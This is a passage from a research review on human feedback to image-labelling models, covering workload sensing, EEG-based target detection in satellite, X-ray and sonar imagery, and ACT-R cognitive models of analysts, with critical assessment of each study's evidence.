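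Newer work also measures workload without showing that adapting to it helps. *Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load* (2026) recorded mouse movements, eye movements, skin conductance and heart signals from 29 people answering questions on a screen. It identifies signals that respond to difficulty or time pressure in less than 20 seconds, which is fast enough for many batches of corrections. The researchers propose responses such as clarifying a question, changing the timing or offering a short break, but did not test them. In *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates*, Aygun, Fu and colleagues present software that tracks workload from pupil size. They hypothesise that robots that adapt to this workload will improve a team's performance.

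### Closed-loop tests from 2025 and 2026

*Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (2025), by van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues, describes the most relevant recent test. They used EEG to adjust the difficulty of a flight simulator for 15 Royal Netherlands Air Force pilots, most of whom had little flying experience. After each two-minute exercise, a classifier labelled the pilot's workload "low" or "high", and the next exercise was one level harder or easier, on a scale from clear weather to heavy fog with a false horizon. Each pilot also flew a fixed sequence from easiest to hardest.

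The adaptive version made no significant difference to workload, engagement, simulator sickness or flying performance. None of the 15 pilots had noticed that the difficulty was following their workload. Ten preferred the adaptive version, but only after the researchers had explained what it did.

The control rule may be one reason, because it had only two categories and neither meant that the difficulty was right. Even with a perfect classifier, a pilot best suited to level 3 would have alternated between level 3 and an adjacent level. Van Weelden and colleagues suggest adding a middle category.

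The classifier was a bigger problem because, for five pilots, it gave the same answer whatever the difficulty, so the system would have moved them to the easiest or hardest level and left them there. It had been trained on data from six other pilots, whose extra workload came from a listening task, whereas the new exercises added visual difficulty. It may therefore have learned to detect listening, or doing two things at once. Because the classifier was so unreliable, the experiment provides little evidence on whether well-timed changes in difficulty would help pilots.

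Letting people set the difficulty themselves may work about as well as having a model set it from sensor data. *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* (2025) compared the two approaches in a virtual-reality training game, where the model used eye movements and body signals. Reported workload did not differ significantly between the two, and a second task added to the load in both. This doesn't prove that the approaches were equally good, but a button is much cheaper than an eye tracker, so the sensors need a clear advantage to justify their price.

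*Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) reports mixed results from a September experiment on controlling a robot remotely with both hands. People whose assistance adapted to their emotional state had fewer negative feelings during the first task than one of the two comparison groups. But they reported the highest average mental workload of the three groups in both the first task (6.2, against 5.9 and 4.3) and the second (8.0, against 7.9 and 7.4). The researchers say that an active assistant can cause friction when the operator is unaware that control is shifting, and that the short sessions gave the system too little time to adjust to each person. An analyst's tool would have weeks to adjust, although her habits and the imagery would also be changing.

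### Adapting a model that is also learning

None of these three tests involved people correcting a model that learned from them. The paper closest to that subject is *A Multimodal Investigation of Controllability and Cognitive Load in Interactive Machine Learning*, by Cedric Bone, Parth Kapur and Cecilia Alm of the Rochester Institute of Technology. The university's announcement, *Bone, Parth, and Alm publish paper on Cognitive Load* (2026), confirms the subject but doesn't mention a system that changes its behaviour when the user is overloaded.

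An earlier experiment shows why overload matters more when the model is learning. In *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, Tegen, Davidsson and Persson asked 18 volunteers to label pictures of cats and dogs. The pictures came in one, three, six or nine streams at once, and the volunteers always had four seconds for the whole set. Each stream had its own model, which started with no labelled examples and learned from every answer. Once a model had enough examples, it preselected a label. If the volunteer didn't change that label, the model treated it as correct and learned from it, as GRAIT does with untouched points.

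In one version, volunteers saw every picture. In the other, they saw only those the model was unsure about, on average 62% of the total. With nine streams, the second version gave them roughly 0.7 seconds per picture instead of 0.4.

With one stream, showing every picture worked about as well as showing a selection, or slightly better. As the number of streams rose, the volunteers' labels got worse. The models trained on every picture became less and less accurate on new pictures, while the accuracy of those trained with the selective version stayed fairly steady. The selection was far from perfect, since the models were right on 85% of the pictures they hid and 64% of those they showed. But hiding some of the easier pictures left people more time for the difficult ones.

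Tegen and colleagues also ran the same sessions with a simulated user who always gave the right label. The gap between the simulated user and real people widened as the workload increased, so such a simulation can make an interactive tool look better than it will be with a busy analyst.

The software in this experiment chose pictures by the model's uncertainty and never measured the volunteers' workload, so it was not adaptive aiding. The results suggest that the software could adapt by showing everything while the analyst has time and hiding the safer guesses when she reports "too much". Someone would still have to check a sample of the hidden guesses, since about one in seven was wrong in this experiment.

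A direct test of that idea, or of the simpler batch-size rule, could use three groups of analysts with the same tool. The first would have a fixed limit on expected errors, as in GRAIT. The second would control the batch size with the three-way button. The third would be yoked, so that each analyst received the batch sizes chosen by someone in the second group. The yoked group is needed because batch size also affects how often the model is trained. Fifty guesses in batches of five give it ten rounds of training, while batches of ten give it only five. Without the yoked group, an improvement could come from more frequent training rather than any change in the analyst's workload.

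## Using brain signals to find targets and label images

The sensors described so far measure how hard an operator is working. EEG can also show that an operator has just seen something she was looking for, which gives implicit feedback about her judgement. Since 2005 the US military has funded research on using this signal to search satellite images faster. In principle, the same signal could label images for a model to learn from, without the analyst using a mouse.

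### The P300 response

When someone is watching for a rare object and it appears, the voltage at the scalp briefly rises. Researchers call this rise the P300 because it is positive and comes roughly 300 milliseconds after the object appears. *EEGFaceSem* (2026), a collection of EEG recordings, shows it clearly. Participants watched a stream of images, each on screen for half a second, and silently noted the ones that matched a given description, without pressing a button. On average, the response lasted from 250 to 600 milliseconds after a matching image appeared.

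The response depends on the viewer's task as well as on the picture. Trumbo, Matzen and colleagues explain in *Through A Scanner Quickly* that viewers have to pay attention and sort what they see into targets and non-targets, and that the response is larger when targets are rare. Experiments therefore usually keep targets to a few per cent of the images.

A single P300 is hard to detect. *Rapid image analysis using neural signals* (Mathan, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2008) reports that responses of this kind measure about 1 to 10 microvolts, while the background activity measures 10 to 100, and that a blink can hide them completely. The traditional solution is to show the same image many times and average the recordings, so that the unrelated activity cancels out. But repeating each image would slow down a search that is meant to be fast, so newer classifiers combine the signals from many electrodes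 after a single showing.

To search a large image this way, software cuts it into small tiles and flashes them one after another in the same place, often ten per second. Researchers call this rapid serial visual presentation. The viewer's eyes can stay still, which saves time, but the brain's responses overlap. Parekh, Subramanian and colleagues point out in *An EEG-based Image Annotation System* (2017) that each tile is on screen for only 100 milliseconds, so two or three more have appeared by the time the P300 to the first arrives.

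### From a second of EEG to a probability

Honeywell's system, which Mathan and colleagues describe, worked like this:

1. The software sent a pulse to the EEG recorder whenever a tile appeared, so that it could match each stretch of EEG to a tile.
2. It filtered out very slow and very fast signals and cut out the EEG around each pulse. With 32 electrodes, each sampled 256 times a second, one second of EEG is 8,192 numbers. Honeywell used the second before the pulse as well as the second after it.
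3. Before the real search, the analyst watched tiles whose contents the researchers already knew. A classifier learned which patterns of voltage went with targets.
4. During the search, the classifier scored the EEG for each new tile, and the software rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1.

The classifier's score is only roughly a probability, because it depends on how common targets were in training. Suppose the classifier learned from equal numbers of target and non-target tiles, and it gives a new tile a score of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a target. If only 4% of the tiles in the real search contain targets, the odds before looking at the EEG are 4 to 96. Multiplying by four gives odds of 16 to 96, or a probability of about 14%. If one tile in 1,000 contains a target, the probability is about 0.4%.

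A high score is a reason to look at a tile again, but it is rarely enough to report a target. Honeywell's software displayed the scores as a contour map over the satellite image, and the analyst could zoom in on the "hotspots".

### Honeywell's test with seven analysts

Honeywell built the system for DARPA's Neurotechnology for Intelligence Analysts programme and tested it on seven military image analysts. The test is one of the few experiments on cognitive feedback whose participants do the job being studied. The analysts looked for surface-to-air missile sites in black-and-white commercial satellite images, which covered more than 200 square kilometres each on average.

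Every analyst searched in two ways. In the ordinary search, they panned and zoomed around the image with a mapping program for as long as they liked. In the rapid search, they watched tiles in bursts of about five seconds and pressed a key as soon as they saw a target. Each tile covered 0.09 square kilometres and stayed on screen for 100 milliseconds, or 150 milliseconds for one analyst who had done badly in training.

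The software trained one classifier on the EEG and another on the key presses, then averaged their scores, giving the EEG score twice the weight. For example, a tile with an EEG score of 0.9 and a key-press score of 0.3 would get (2 × 0.9 + 0.3)/3 = 0.7 before a final rescaling.

| Measure | Ordinary search | Rapid search |
|---|---|---|
| Area searched per second | 0.15 km² | 0.86 km² |
| Targets found | 87% | 96% |
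| Average number of false alarms | 0.8 | 3.9 |

The nearly sixfold difference in speed was statistically significant, but neither difference in accuracy was. The test included only seven analysts, and their results in the ordinary search varied widely, so it could easily have missed a real difference in accuracy in either direction. It doesn't establish that the rapid search finds more targets, or that it is as accurate as the ordinary one.

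The speed also reflects the display rate the researchers chose, so it is less of a finding than it seems. Showing a tile of 0.09 square kilometres every tenth of a second covers 0.9 square kilometres per second, or 0.6 for the analyst with the slower display. Six analysts at 0.9 and one at 0.6 average 0.857, which matches the reported 0.86. The figure therefore seems to leave out the pauses between bursts, which the analysts controlled, and the time needed to check the hotspots afterwards.

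At the reported speeds, an ordinary search of a 200-square-kilometre image takes about 22 minutes, and a rapid search takes about 4. But the rapid search needs about 45 bursts, and if the analyst rests for three seconds between them, it takes about 6 minutes. It is then less than four times as fast as the ordinary search, rather than nearly six. Checking the hotspots and fitting the electrodes would reduce the advantage further, but the saving would still be useful to someone with a whole day of images to search.

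### How much of the gain came from the EEG

No analyst in the test used the rapid display with key presses alone, so the EEG's contribution is unknown. The display would have run just as fast without electrodes, so the EEG could only have affected how accurately the system picked out the right tiles.

EEG probably carries some useful information. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people looked for ships in satellite images for an hour. A classifier trained on the first 20 minutes could still separate target from non-target tiles in the last 20, with an AUC of at least 0.90 (0.5 is chance).

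The main argument against relying on key presses is timing. Makeig (2007) warns in *Phase I Analysis Report for UCSD/SoCal NIA Team* that a press may not show which image the analyst reacted to, and that pressing may distract the analyst from the next few images. The report describes another team's work for the same programme. Makeig's team showed up to 12 images per second. If an analyst's reaction time varies by a quarter of a second either way, a press at ten images per second narrows the target down to about five images.

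For Honeywell's task, that may have been precise enough. The tiles appeared in the order they lay on the ground, so five in a row would usually form a strip about 1.5 kilometres long and 300 metres wide. An analyst could zoom in on the strip and find a missile site in a few seconds. Mathan and colleagues themselves say that key presses can give accurate results in a rapid display and work better than EEG for some people.

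A newer study shows that rapid presentation can help without brain recording. In *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream*, Diaz, Becker and colleagues (2025), including a researcher from a US Navy medical laboratory, asked students to find one letter C facing the wrong way among 24. The students had 3.6 seconds either to look at the whole display or to watch its 24 parts flash past, then pressed a button to answer. They found 63% of the targets in the whole display and almost 70% in the stream. The advantage also appeared in crowded cartoon scenes, though partly because participants were more willing to say the target was present. Diaz and colleagues think people searching a whole image under time pressure waste time on unhelpful eye movements.

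The students didn't have to show which part of the image contained the target, so the study doesn't settle whether a button could replace EEG in a real search. It does suggest that some of Honeywell's result came from the display.

### The 12-analyst trial and the question of fielding

Seffers, in *Brainwaves Boost Intelligence*, reports a later trial in the same programme. Twelve Defense Department analysts searched images covering 225 to 300 square kilometres for missile sites and city helipads. According to the programme's documents, they showed "a minimum of 600 percent improvement" over traditional methods. Seffers gives no accuracy figures and mentions no comparison with key presses alone. DARPA's programme manager, Todd Hughes, more cautiously expected the final system to "at least double" an analyst's speed.

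In the last phase, three prototypes competed at a test facility owned by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Teledyne's combined EEG with eye tracking, Honeywell's combined EEG with button presses, and a third, from Columbia University and the company Neuromatters, let analysts jump to the most promising parts of an image. When Seffers wrote, the agency had not yet decided which of them to field, if any, and it is unclear whether analysts ever used one in their work.

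In the 2007 report, Makeig had already doubted that rapid search would be the best use of the technology. He expected more from some untested combination of monitoring, classification and feedback, which might help to train analysts or keep them alert.

### Targets that don't look alike

Missile sites were favourable targets because they tend to share a layout of a few launchers in a ring, joined by paths. Trumbo and colleagues, at Sandia National Laboratories, tested what happens when targets vary more. Twelve professional airport screeners watched bursts of 50 tiles from X-rays of luggage, at ten per second, and then said whether they had seen a weapon. Only one of the two types of weapon had a typical appearance.

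| What the burst contained | Reported a weapon, top view | Reported a weapon, side view |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon of typical appearance | 98% | 65% |
| Weapon of varied appearance | 39% | 32% |
| No weapon | 25% | 28% |

The weapons of varied appearance produced no detectable P300, and the screeners reported them only slightly more often than they reported weapons that weren't there. The US airport security agency had rated the images easy. At this speed, EEG apparently could not detect weapons that the viewers had failed to recognise. An army that hides or disguises its launchers would probably cause the same problem.

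Small targets cause another problem. Mathan and colleagues note that 100 milliseconds is too short to move the eyes around a tile, so a viewer may miss anything far from its centre. Overlapping the tiles would help, but the search would take longer.

### Finding mines in sonar images

Software can help put the target near the centre of the tile by finding the candidates first. Barngrover and colleagues, in *A Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) for the Detection of Mine-Like Objects*, tried this on 450 sonar images from San Diego Bay, which included 150 views of inert mines. Those views showed only 17 objects, so they were less varied than views of 150 different mines would have been.

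UC San Diego's *Computer scientists combine computer vision and brain computer interface* describes an experiment in which six volunteers wearing EEG headsets looked for mines in images of the seabed. They first viewed large tiles cut from the images, at five tiles per second, and did badly because a mine took up very little of each tile. A classifier then searched the images for typical patterns of light and dark, and the volunteers saw only small tiles around its candidates. Everyone reportedly did better than with the unfiltered images. The search also took much less time, because the software had removed most of the seabed before anyone looked.

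The benefit over the software alone, which is the more important comparison, was small and uneven. At the software's strictest setting, which gave the best combined results, some volunteers improved on the software's results and others made them worse. Barngrover and colleagues describe a couple of the improvements as marginal and conclude that the system depends heavily on the viewer. At that setting, the software had also missed about a tenth of the mines, which no viewer could recover.

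The software forwarded only 415 candidates at this setting, about a third of them mines. Targets must be rarer than that to produce a good P300, so the researchers added almost 3,000 tiles of empty seabed to bring the share of mines down to 4%. At a fifth of a second each, the 3,400 tiles took more than 11 minutes to show. In the same time, a person could have looked at each of the 415 candidates for 1.6 seconds and pressed a key, but the researchers did not test that. Some of the volunteers' success may be due to the added tiles, which were easier to reject than the software's real mistakes.

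In a final version, another classifier combined the image features with the EEG scores of five or six people. It did better than both the original software and the best single volunteer. But the researchers didn't train the same classifier on the image features alone, so the improvement may have come from the extra training.

### Pooling the signals of 16 viewers

Combining several people's signals can reduce noise. If each person's EEG score contains independent random error, averaging 16 scores cuts the error to a quarter (1/√16). Solon, Gordon and colleagues tested this approach for the Army Research Laboratory in *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Human Interest Detection in Complex and Dynamic Settings* (2018).

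Sixteen men watched a 15-minute video of a drive through a virtual town. About every three seconds, a person or a table appeared for one second, and the viewers pressed one of two buttons to say whether it was a threat, such as a man with a gun. They could look anywhere, so the software examined the EEG each time their eyes came to rest. It then averaged the viewers' scores for each frame.

With all 16 viewers, the AUC was 0.87 for clear video and 0.77 for video with dense fog. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen frame with a target scores higher than one without. In fog, viewers took longer to find the targets and their timing varied more, so their responses were less closely aligned in time. Adding viewers improved results in both conditions, up to about 14 viewers.

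The classifier had been trained on 80 recordings from five other experiments, none of which involved these viewers or this task. Working without new calibration matters more than another point or two of accuracy, because an army could not calibrate a classifier for every new street.

However, the method takes a lot of labour. Sixteen people each watching 15 minutes of video adds up to four hours of work. They were also pressing buttons, so the classifier may partly have detected their preparation to press. Solon and colleagues did not compare the pooled EEG with pooled button presses. They analysed the recordings afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how well the system would work live.

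### Brain signals as training labels

An EEG score can serve as a label for the image the person was looking at. Parekh and colleagues tried this by showing everyday pictures, at ten per second, to five graduate students wearing a consumer headset with 14 electrodes. In each test, 200 of 2,500 pictures showed the chosen object, such as a panda or a pizza.

On the simpler of two picture collections, the classifier found 81% of the targets, and 66% of the pictures it labelled "target" were targets. In a test of this size, that means about 162 correct labels, 83 wrong ones and 38 missed targets. The researchers then used an existing image-recognition model to sort the labelled pictures into two groups by appearance, assuming that the real targets would look alike and the mistakes would not. After they removed the mixed group, 99% of the remaining labels were right.

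That last step probably depends more on the image model than on the students' brain signals. Pandas are easier to separate from sofas and bicycles than missile sites are from quarries. The grouping might also discard the one launcher with an unusual layout, which would be the most useful example for training a defence model.

The "target" labels also become much less reliable when targets are rarer. The classifier mislabelled 83 of the 2,300 non-target pictures, or about 3.6%. If it labelled 10,000 satellite tiles with the same accuracy, and ten contained targets, it would find about eight of them but also mislabel about 360 other tiles. Only about 2% of its "target" labels would be right.

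A model can still learn from noisy labels if the training takes their uncertainty into account. The software could use the EEG score itself, *q*, as a "soft" label instead of rounding it to 0 or 1. A standard penalty for the model's prediction *p* is

−[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the EEG gives a tile a 70% chance of being a target.

| Model's prediction *p* | Penalty with *q* rounded up to 1 | Penalty with *q* = 0.7 |
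|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.76 |

Training on the rounded label pushes the model towards certainty, whereas the soft label gives the lowest penalty when the model predicts exactly 0.7, so one doubtful tile has less influence. The soft label works only if *q* is close to a real probability, which requires correcting it for how rare targets are.

Random errors matter less as the number of examples grows, but consistent ones do not average out. If viewers regularly mistake quarries for missile sites, the model will learn to do the same. An analyst who confirmed the highest-scoring tiles before training would prevent many of these errors, but each confirmation is an ordinary label that needs no EEG. Parekh and colleagues did not train a detector on their labels, so they didn't show that one would learn anything useful from them.

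### What the method offers beside modern detectors

When DARPA's programme began, software was poor at finding objects in satellite images, and an analyst usually had to look over the whole area. Detectors are now much better, and some can find a new type of object from its name or a single example. EEG is therefore worth using only if it improves on a good detector.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant test in *Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection*. A detector judged whether pictures contained a camouflaged object, and software replaced the detector's least certain answers with answers from a viewer's EEG. The detector alone had a balanced accuracy of 89.9%. Adding one viewer's EEG raised this to 92.6%, averaged across eight viewers, or about seven more correct answers in a test set of 250 pictures.

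The EEG classifier was only 77% accurate by itself, but it helped because the detector's confidence scores indicated fairly well when the detector was likely to be wrong. On the least certain fifth of a separate set of pictures, the detector was right only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Replacing about a fifth of the detector's answers with the EEG classifier's worked best. Replacing two-fifths removed most of the benefit, because many of the replaced answers were ones the detector usually got right.

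Yang and colleagues also noticed that people could easily reject many of the detector's false alarms but had difficulty seeing the objects it had missed. This kind of human check may therefore be better at removing false alarms than at finding hidden targets.

But this experiment doesn't show that the check needs EEG either. The pictures appeared only once a second, and to keep targets rare, the software put at least three ordinary pictures between any two doubtful ones. Showing fifty doubtful pictures this way would take more than three minutes. In that time, a viewer could spend nearly four seconds on each doubtful picture and answer by pressing a key, probably more accurately than a classifier with 77% accuracy.

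Sorting targets into types is harder still. *Exploring EEG and Eye Movement Fusion for Multi-Class Target RSVP-BCI* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 43 people viewed overhead images at ten per second, with two kinds of target in each task. A classifier using both EEG and eye tracking reached a balanced accuracy of 69 to 74%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three categories. Eye tracking contributed about five percentage points. The classifier scored lowest at telling civil from non-civil aircraft, the task closest to a military analyst's work. It was trained on each person's own recordings, and everyone kept their head on a chin rest.

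Some of these practical obstacles may shrink. *Integrating Language-Image Prior into EEG Decoding for Cross-Task Zero-Calibration RSVP-BCI* (2025) addresses the need to recalibrate for each new search, using searches for planes in satellite images, cars seen from drones and people in streets. *Spatio-Temporal Progressive Attention Model for EEG Classification in Rapid Serial Visual Presentation* (2025) deals with small targets in infrared images. Better decoding would make EEG more competitive with a key press, but both studies still rely on people watching a rapid stream of pictures.

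For an analyst at a desk, it is simpler to let a detector search the whole image and show her the doubtful tiles slowly enough for her to answer with a key. Her answers would also be cleaner training labels than any these experiments obtained from EEG. Brain signals are more likely to be useful where pressing a key would get in the way, such as when members of a patrol are scanning a street with their hands full. Solon and colleagues had this kind of use in mind, although their viewers sat in front of a video and pressed buttons.

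## Simulating the operator with a cognitive model

Modelled feedback uses a computer simulation of the operator to predict how she would react to an image. This could avoid the need for sensors such as electrodes, which are intrusive, and for questions, which interrupt the work. Corrections take no extra effort, but they arrive only after the model has gone wrong, as at Johnson Lake. A simulation can run on a new image before the analyst has seen it, so the software might receive a warning before the first bad batch.

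Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory tried simulating the operator in 2023, using the cognitive architecture ACT-R and an extension that models eye movements. Their results are hard to interpret because the paper's text is inconsistent with its main table.

### How ACT-R and EMMA work

ACT-R stands for "adaptive control of thought–rational". In Anderson, Bothell and colleagues' *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, it has separate modules for abilities such as seeing, moving and remembering, and a set of if-then rules that coordinates them. Each module has one or more buffers, and a buffer holds at most one item at a time. Together, the buffers serve as the simulated person's working memory.

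A simulated analyst checking a point on a shoreline might go through these steps:

1. One buffer holds the goal, "check the next point".
2. ACT-R looks for a rule that fits what is in the buffers, such as "if the goal is to check a point and no point is in view, look for one".
3. That rule sends a request to the vision module.
4. The vision module puts what it finds in its own buffer.
5. The new contents fit a different rule, and the cycle repeats until a rule makes the simulated hand click the mouse.

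ACT-R produces a timed record of what the simulated person looked at, remembered and clicked.

The cognitive model makes two requests to see an object, as Nyamsuren and Taatgen explain in *Pre-attentive and Attentive Vision Module*. A "where" request finds the location of an object that fits a description, and takes no time. A "what" request moves the eyes there and identifies the object, which always takes 85 milliseconds. But real people recognise a familiar word in front of them faster than an unfamiliar one at the edge of their view.

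The EMMA extension makes these times vary. In *An integrated model of eye movements and visual encoding*, Salvucci (2001) separates attention from eye movement, so the simulated person can attend to something before their eyes reach it. The time needed to identify an object depends on how often the person meets such objects and how far it is from where they are looking. After a preparation period, the eye movement itself takes about 20 milliseconds plus 2 for each degree it covers, so a 10-degree movement takes about 40 milliseconds. Salvucci tested EMMA on equation solving, reading and visual search.

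Nyamsuren and Taatgen think both programs suit text and buttons better than complicated scenes. Standard ACT-R treats everything on the screen as visible, and neither program accounts for how a conspicuous object draws the eye. These limitations probably matter little for a curve on a graph, but they would matter for an analyst looking for faint vehicle tracks beside a bright metal roof.

### The 2023 threshold experiment

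Scheueman and colleagues used the same task as the closed-loop experiment on uncertainty, in which a user marks where a falling curve becomes "low". The curve is S-shaped and has 100 points. Its basic formula is

*y* = 1/(1 + exp(*k*(*x* − *m*)))

where *m* is the middle of the drop and *k* sets how steep it is. As before, there were 30 runs, each with seven trials of five types of curve. The paper describes all five as noisy, but in Bishof and colleagues' fuller account the first two have no noise. The third has noise at scattered points, the fourth has it in patches, and the fifth has it all the way along. Moving from one type to the next imitates concept drift.

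The software used naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence and combines them. One naive Bayes model predicted where the user would put the mark. Another estimated how likely that prediction was to fall within a set distance of the user's actual mark. The researchers compared two versions of this second model. The baseline version used only features of the curve, while the "cognitive" version also used times from a simulated person scanning the curve.

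The simulated person doesn't judge the curve at all. Where a curve becomes low is partly a matter of opinion, so the ACT-R program picks a point at random, and the researchers use only the timing of its eye movements. EMMA gives a scan time for each place where the simulated eyes stop long enough to take in the curve. Every other point gets a scan time of 0, so the researchers fill the gaps with this formula:

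*t* = *t*₀ + (*p* − *p*₀)(*t*₁ − *t*₀)/(*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Here *p* is the position of the point, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the positions of the stops on either side of it, and *t*₀ and *t*₁ are the times of those stops. Suppose the eyes stop at position 20 after 0.30 seconds and at position 50 after 0.90 seconds.

- At position 30, *t* = 0.30 + (10 × 0.60)/30 = 0.50 seconds.
- At position 45, *t* = 0.30 + (25 × 0.60)/30 = 0.80 seconds.

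The formula interpolates linearly between two known times. The cognitive version also used the original scan time and the time of the next stop, which is 0.90 seconds for both of these positions.

These times may help because they carry information about how hard the curve is to read, since the number of stops depends on the curve's shape and noise. Scheueman and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adding psychological features to a random forest made it much better at predicting people's choices.

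But software can measure noise directly from the curve, without simulating anyone. And if the simulated eyes move steadily from left to right, a point's scan time adds little information beyond its position. The researchers didn't include a baseline with a simple measure of noise, so their results don't show whether the simulated person adds anything.

### A table that contradicts the text

Scheueman and colleagues conclude that the two versions were about equally good in early trials and that the cognitive one predicted the machine's errors better in later ones. Their table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, so lower should be better.

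| Type of curve | Baseline | Cognitive version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.287 | 0.329 | +0.042 |
| 2 | 0.551 | 0.581 | +0.030 |
| 3 | 0.586 | 0.612 | +0.026 |
| 4 | 0.510 | 0.582 | +0.072 |
| 5 | 0.545 | 0.605 | +0.060 |

In the results as printed, the cognitive version did worse than the baseline on all five types of curve, with the largest gaps on the last two. The paper concludes the opposite and does not resolve the contradiction.

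The table may be mislabelled. If its figures are really 1 minus the error, higher is better and the table agrees with the text. Bishof and colleagues report their results for the same task in that form, and they found that a similar baseline did very badly on the first type of curve, where the classifier was always right but the baseline had little confidence in it. The table's figure of 0.287 for that curve fits this finding if it is a score, because it would be the baseline's worst result. If it is an error, it would be the baseline's best result by far. The paper's charts have the same problem. Their axis is labelled "mean absolute error", but the caption describes the cognitive version's performance as "higher" in later trials.

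This explanation is likely but unconfirmed. Neither Scheuerman's publication list, which runs to 2023, nor the workshop paper's bibliographic record includes a corrected version. Bishof and colleagues' article came out later the same year, but it doesn't test simulated scan times.

Even if the figures are scores, the improvement is small. The average rises from about 0.50 to 0.54, or roughly 9%, whereas feedback from real corrections improved the score by about 45%. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the table doesn't show how close a guess had to be to count as correct. A score of 0.54 also means that the stated confidence was off by 46 percentage points on average, while a program that always answered "50%" could never be off by more than 50.

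The experiment also doesn't show whether a simulation can give an early warning. The uncertainty model has to learn from the user's marks what the scan times mean, and Scheueman and colleagues say this took some trials. After that, the model can help with a new type of curve only if the same scan times still correspond to the same kinds of error. The best test would be the first curve after each change, where the closed-loop method sometimes did worse than its baseline, but Scheueman and colleagues don't discuss those curves separately.

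### How consistently people judge the curves

A simulated person who picks a point at random can't show how real people choose one. Elijah Nieman, a doctoral student at Michigan Technological University, studied this during a 2025 internship at the Naval Research Laboratory. His mentor was Jaelle Scheuerman (misprinted as "Scheueman" in the 2023 paper). Michigan Tech's *Husky's Research Helps Navy AI Systems Make Better Choices* describes the study.

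Nieman recruited ordinary people through an online platform and asked them to mark where each curve went from high to low. He repeated some curves to check whether a person marked the same curve in the same place each time. People were more consistent on steep curves, even heavily distorted ones, than on shallow ones. Most kept much the same approach throughout, and "only a few people had dramatic shifts in judgment policy".

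These findings are preliminary, and the university's article doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the differences. The participants weren't analysts and had no mission that made their marks matter. Nieman plans to add context and motivation, then have people mark whole boundaries, which would be much closer to tracing a shoreline.

The formula for the curve partly explains why shallow curves are harder. Suppose one person thinks the curve becomes low when it has fallen to half its height, and another waits until it has fallen to a quarter. Their marks will be ln 3/*k* apart, or about 1.1/*k*. On a steep curve with *k* = 50, that is 0.02 of the graph's width. On a shallow one with *k* = 5, it is 0.22. If a guess has to be within 0.1 of the user's mark, this difference is large enough to count as an error only on the shallow curve. A tool that learned from both people would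 appear to make many mistakes on shallow curves because the two people disagreed about what "low" means.

### Changing data and changing judgement

Both the data and the analyst's judgement can drift. Nieman points out that people adapt well to new situations but may judge the same thing differently as they tire. Either kind of drift can lead the analyst to correct guesses she would previously have accepted, but the right response depends on which kind is the cause.

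If a lake has shrunk, the old labels are misleading and the tool should learn quickly from the new ones. If the lake is the same but the analyst is tired, the old labels are probably better, and learning quickly from the new ones would make the model worse. The analyst may also have changed her judgement on purpose, perhaps because a ship with a deeper hull needs a wider safety margin. The tool should then follow her new labels even though the images haven't changed.

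Repeating an old image, as Nieman did with the curves, can help to tell these cases apart.

| What changed | Her marks on repeated images | What the tool should do |
|---|---|---|
| The data | Stay in the same place | Rely less on old labels |
| Her judgement, through fatigue | Become erratic or creep over time | Rely less on new labels and suggest a break |
| Her judgement, on purpose | Move and then stay put | Follow the new labels and ask her to confirm the change |

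One repeated image is weak evidence because an analyst's marks vary even on the same curve. If her marks normally have a standard deviation of 0.03, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 0.042 (0.03 × √2). A shift of 0.05 could easily be normal variation, but a shift of 0.12 is nearly three standard deviations and deserves attention.

Repeats also take time, about 5% of the analyst's shift if one image in 20 is a repeat. She may also recognise a particular lake and remember where she put the line, which is much less likely with a plain curve.

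### Training a model on simulated operators

Simulated operators can also supply training data. In *Using Cognitive Models to Train Big Data Models with Small Data*, Trafton, Hiatt and colleagues (2020) did this for a task in which people supervised five simulated drones. The map had five targets and 18 danger areas, and one danger area moved every four seconds. Operators often had to redirect a drone to a different target. The researchers wanted software to predict which target an operator was about to choose, so that it could highlight that target or select it in advance.

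Ten trained volunteers did the task while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Collecting and labelling the data took at least 80 hours and produced 200 examples of someone redirecting a drone, too few to train a deep neural network well.

The researchers therefore wrote two ACT-R models of how people do the task. In the planning model, the simulated operator chooses a new target before clicking on the drone. In the opportunistic model, the operator clicks on the drone first and then looks for somewhere to send it. The researchers ran each model 20,000 times. The simulated examples came with correct labels, because the program recorded the goal behind every glance and click.

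| Method of predicting the target | Correct |
|---|---|
| The target the operator looked at most | 23% |
| The last target the operator looked at | 30% |
| Neural network trained on the human examples | 40% |
| Naive Bayes trained on the human examples | 55% |

All the networks trained on simulated examples beat the network trained only on human ones. Using both strategies worked better than using either alone, even with the same total number of examples, and beat naive Bayes. Adding the human examples to the simulated ones improved performance slightly further.

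This is the best evidence that simulated operators can help a machine learn. But the improvement is smaller when measured against naive Bayes, which reached 55% on the same 200 human examples, than against the network that reached 40%. Trafton and colleagues also wrote the strategies using their limited human data, and they don't say whether they kept each person's examples together when they split the data for testing. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the predictions would work for a new operator.

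The simulation replaced most of the training data, but the finished network still needs an eye tracker to follow the real operator's gaze. The researchers tested only the predictions, so it is unknown whether highlighting the predicted target would help operators.

A similar approach might improve tests of interactive tools. A simulated user who hurries, forgets and overlooks things would be more realistic than the one in Tegen and colleagues' experiment, who was always right.

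### Simulating intelligence work

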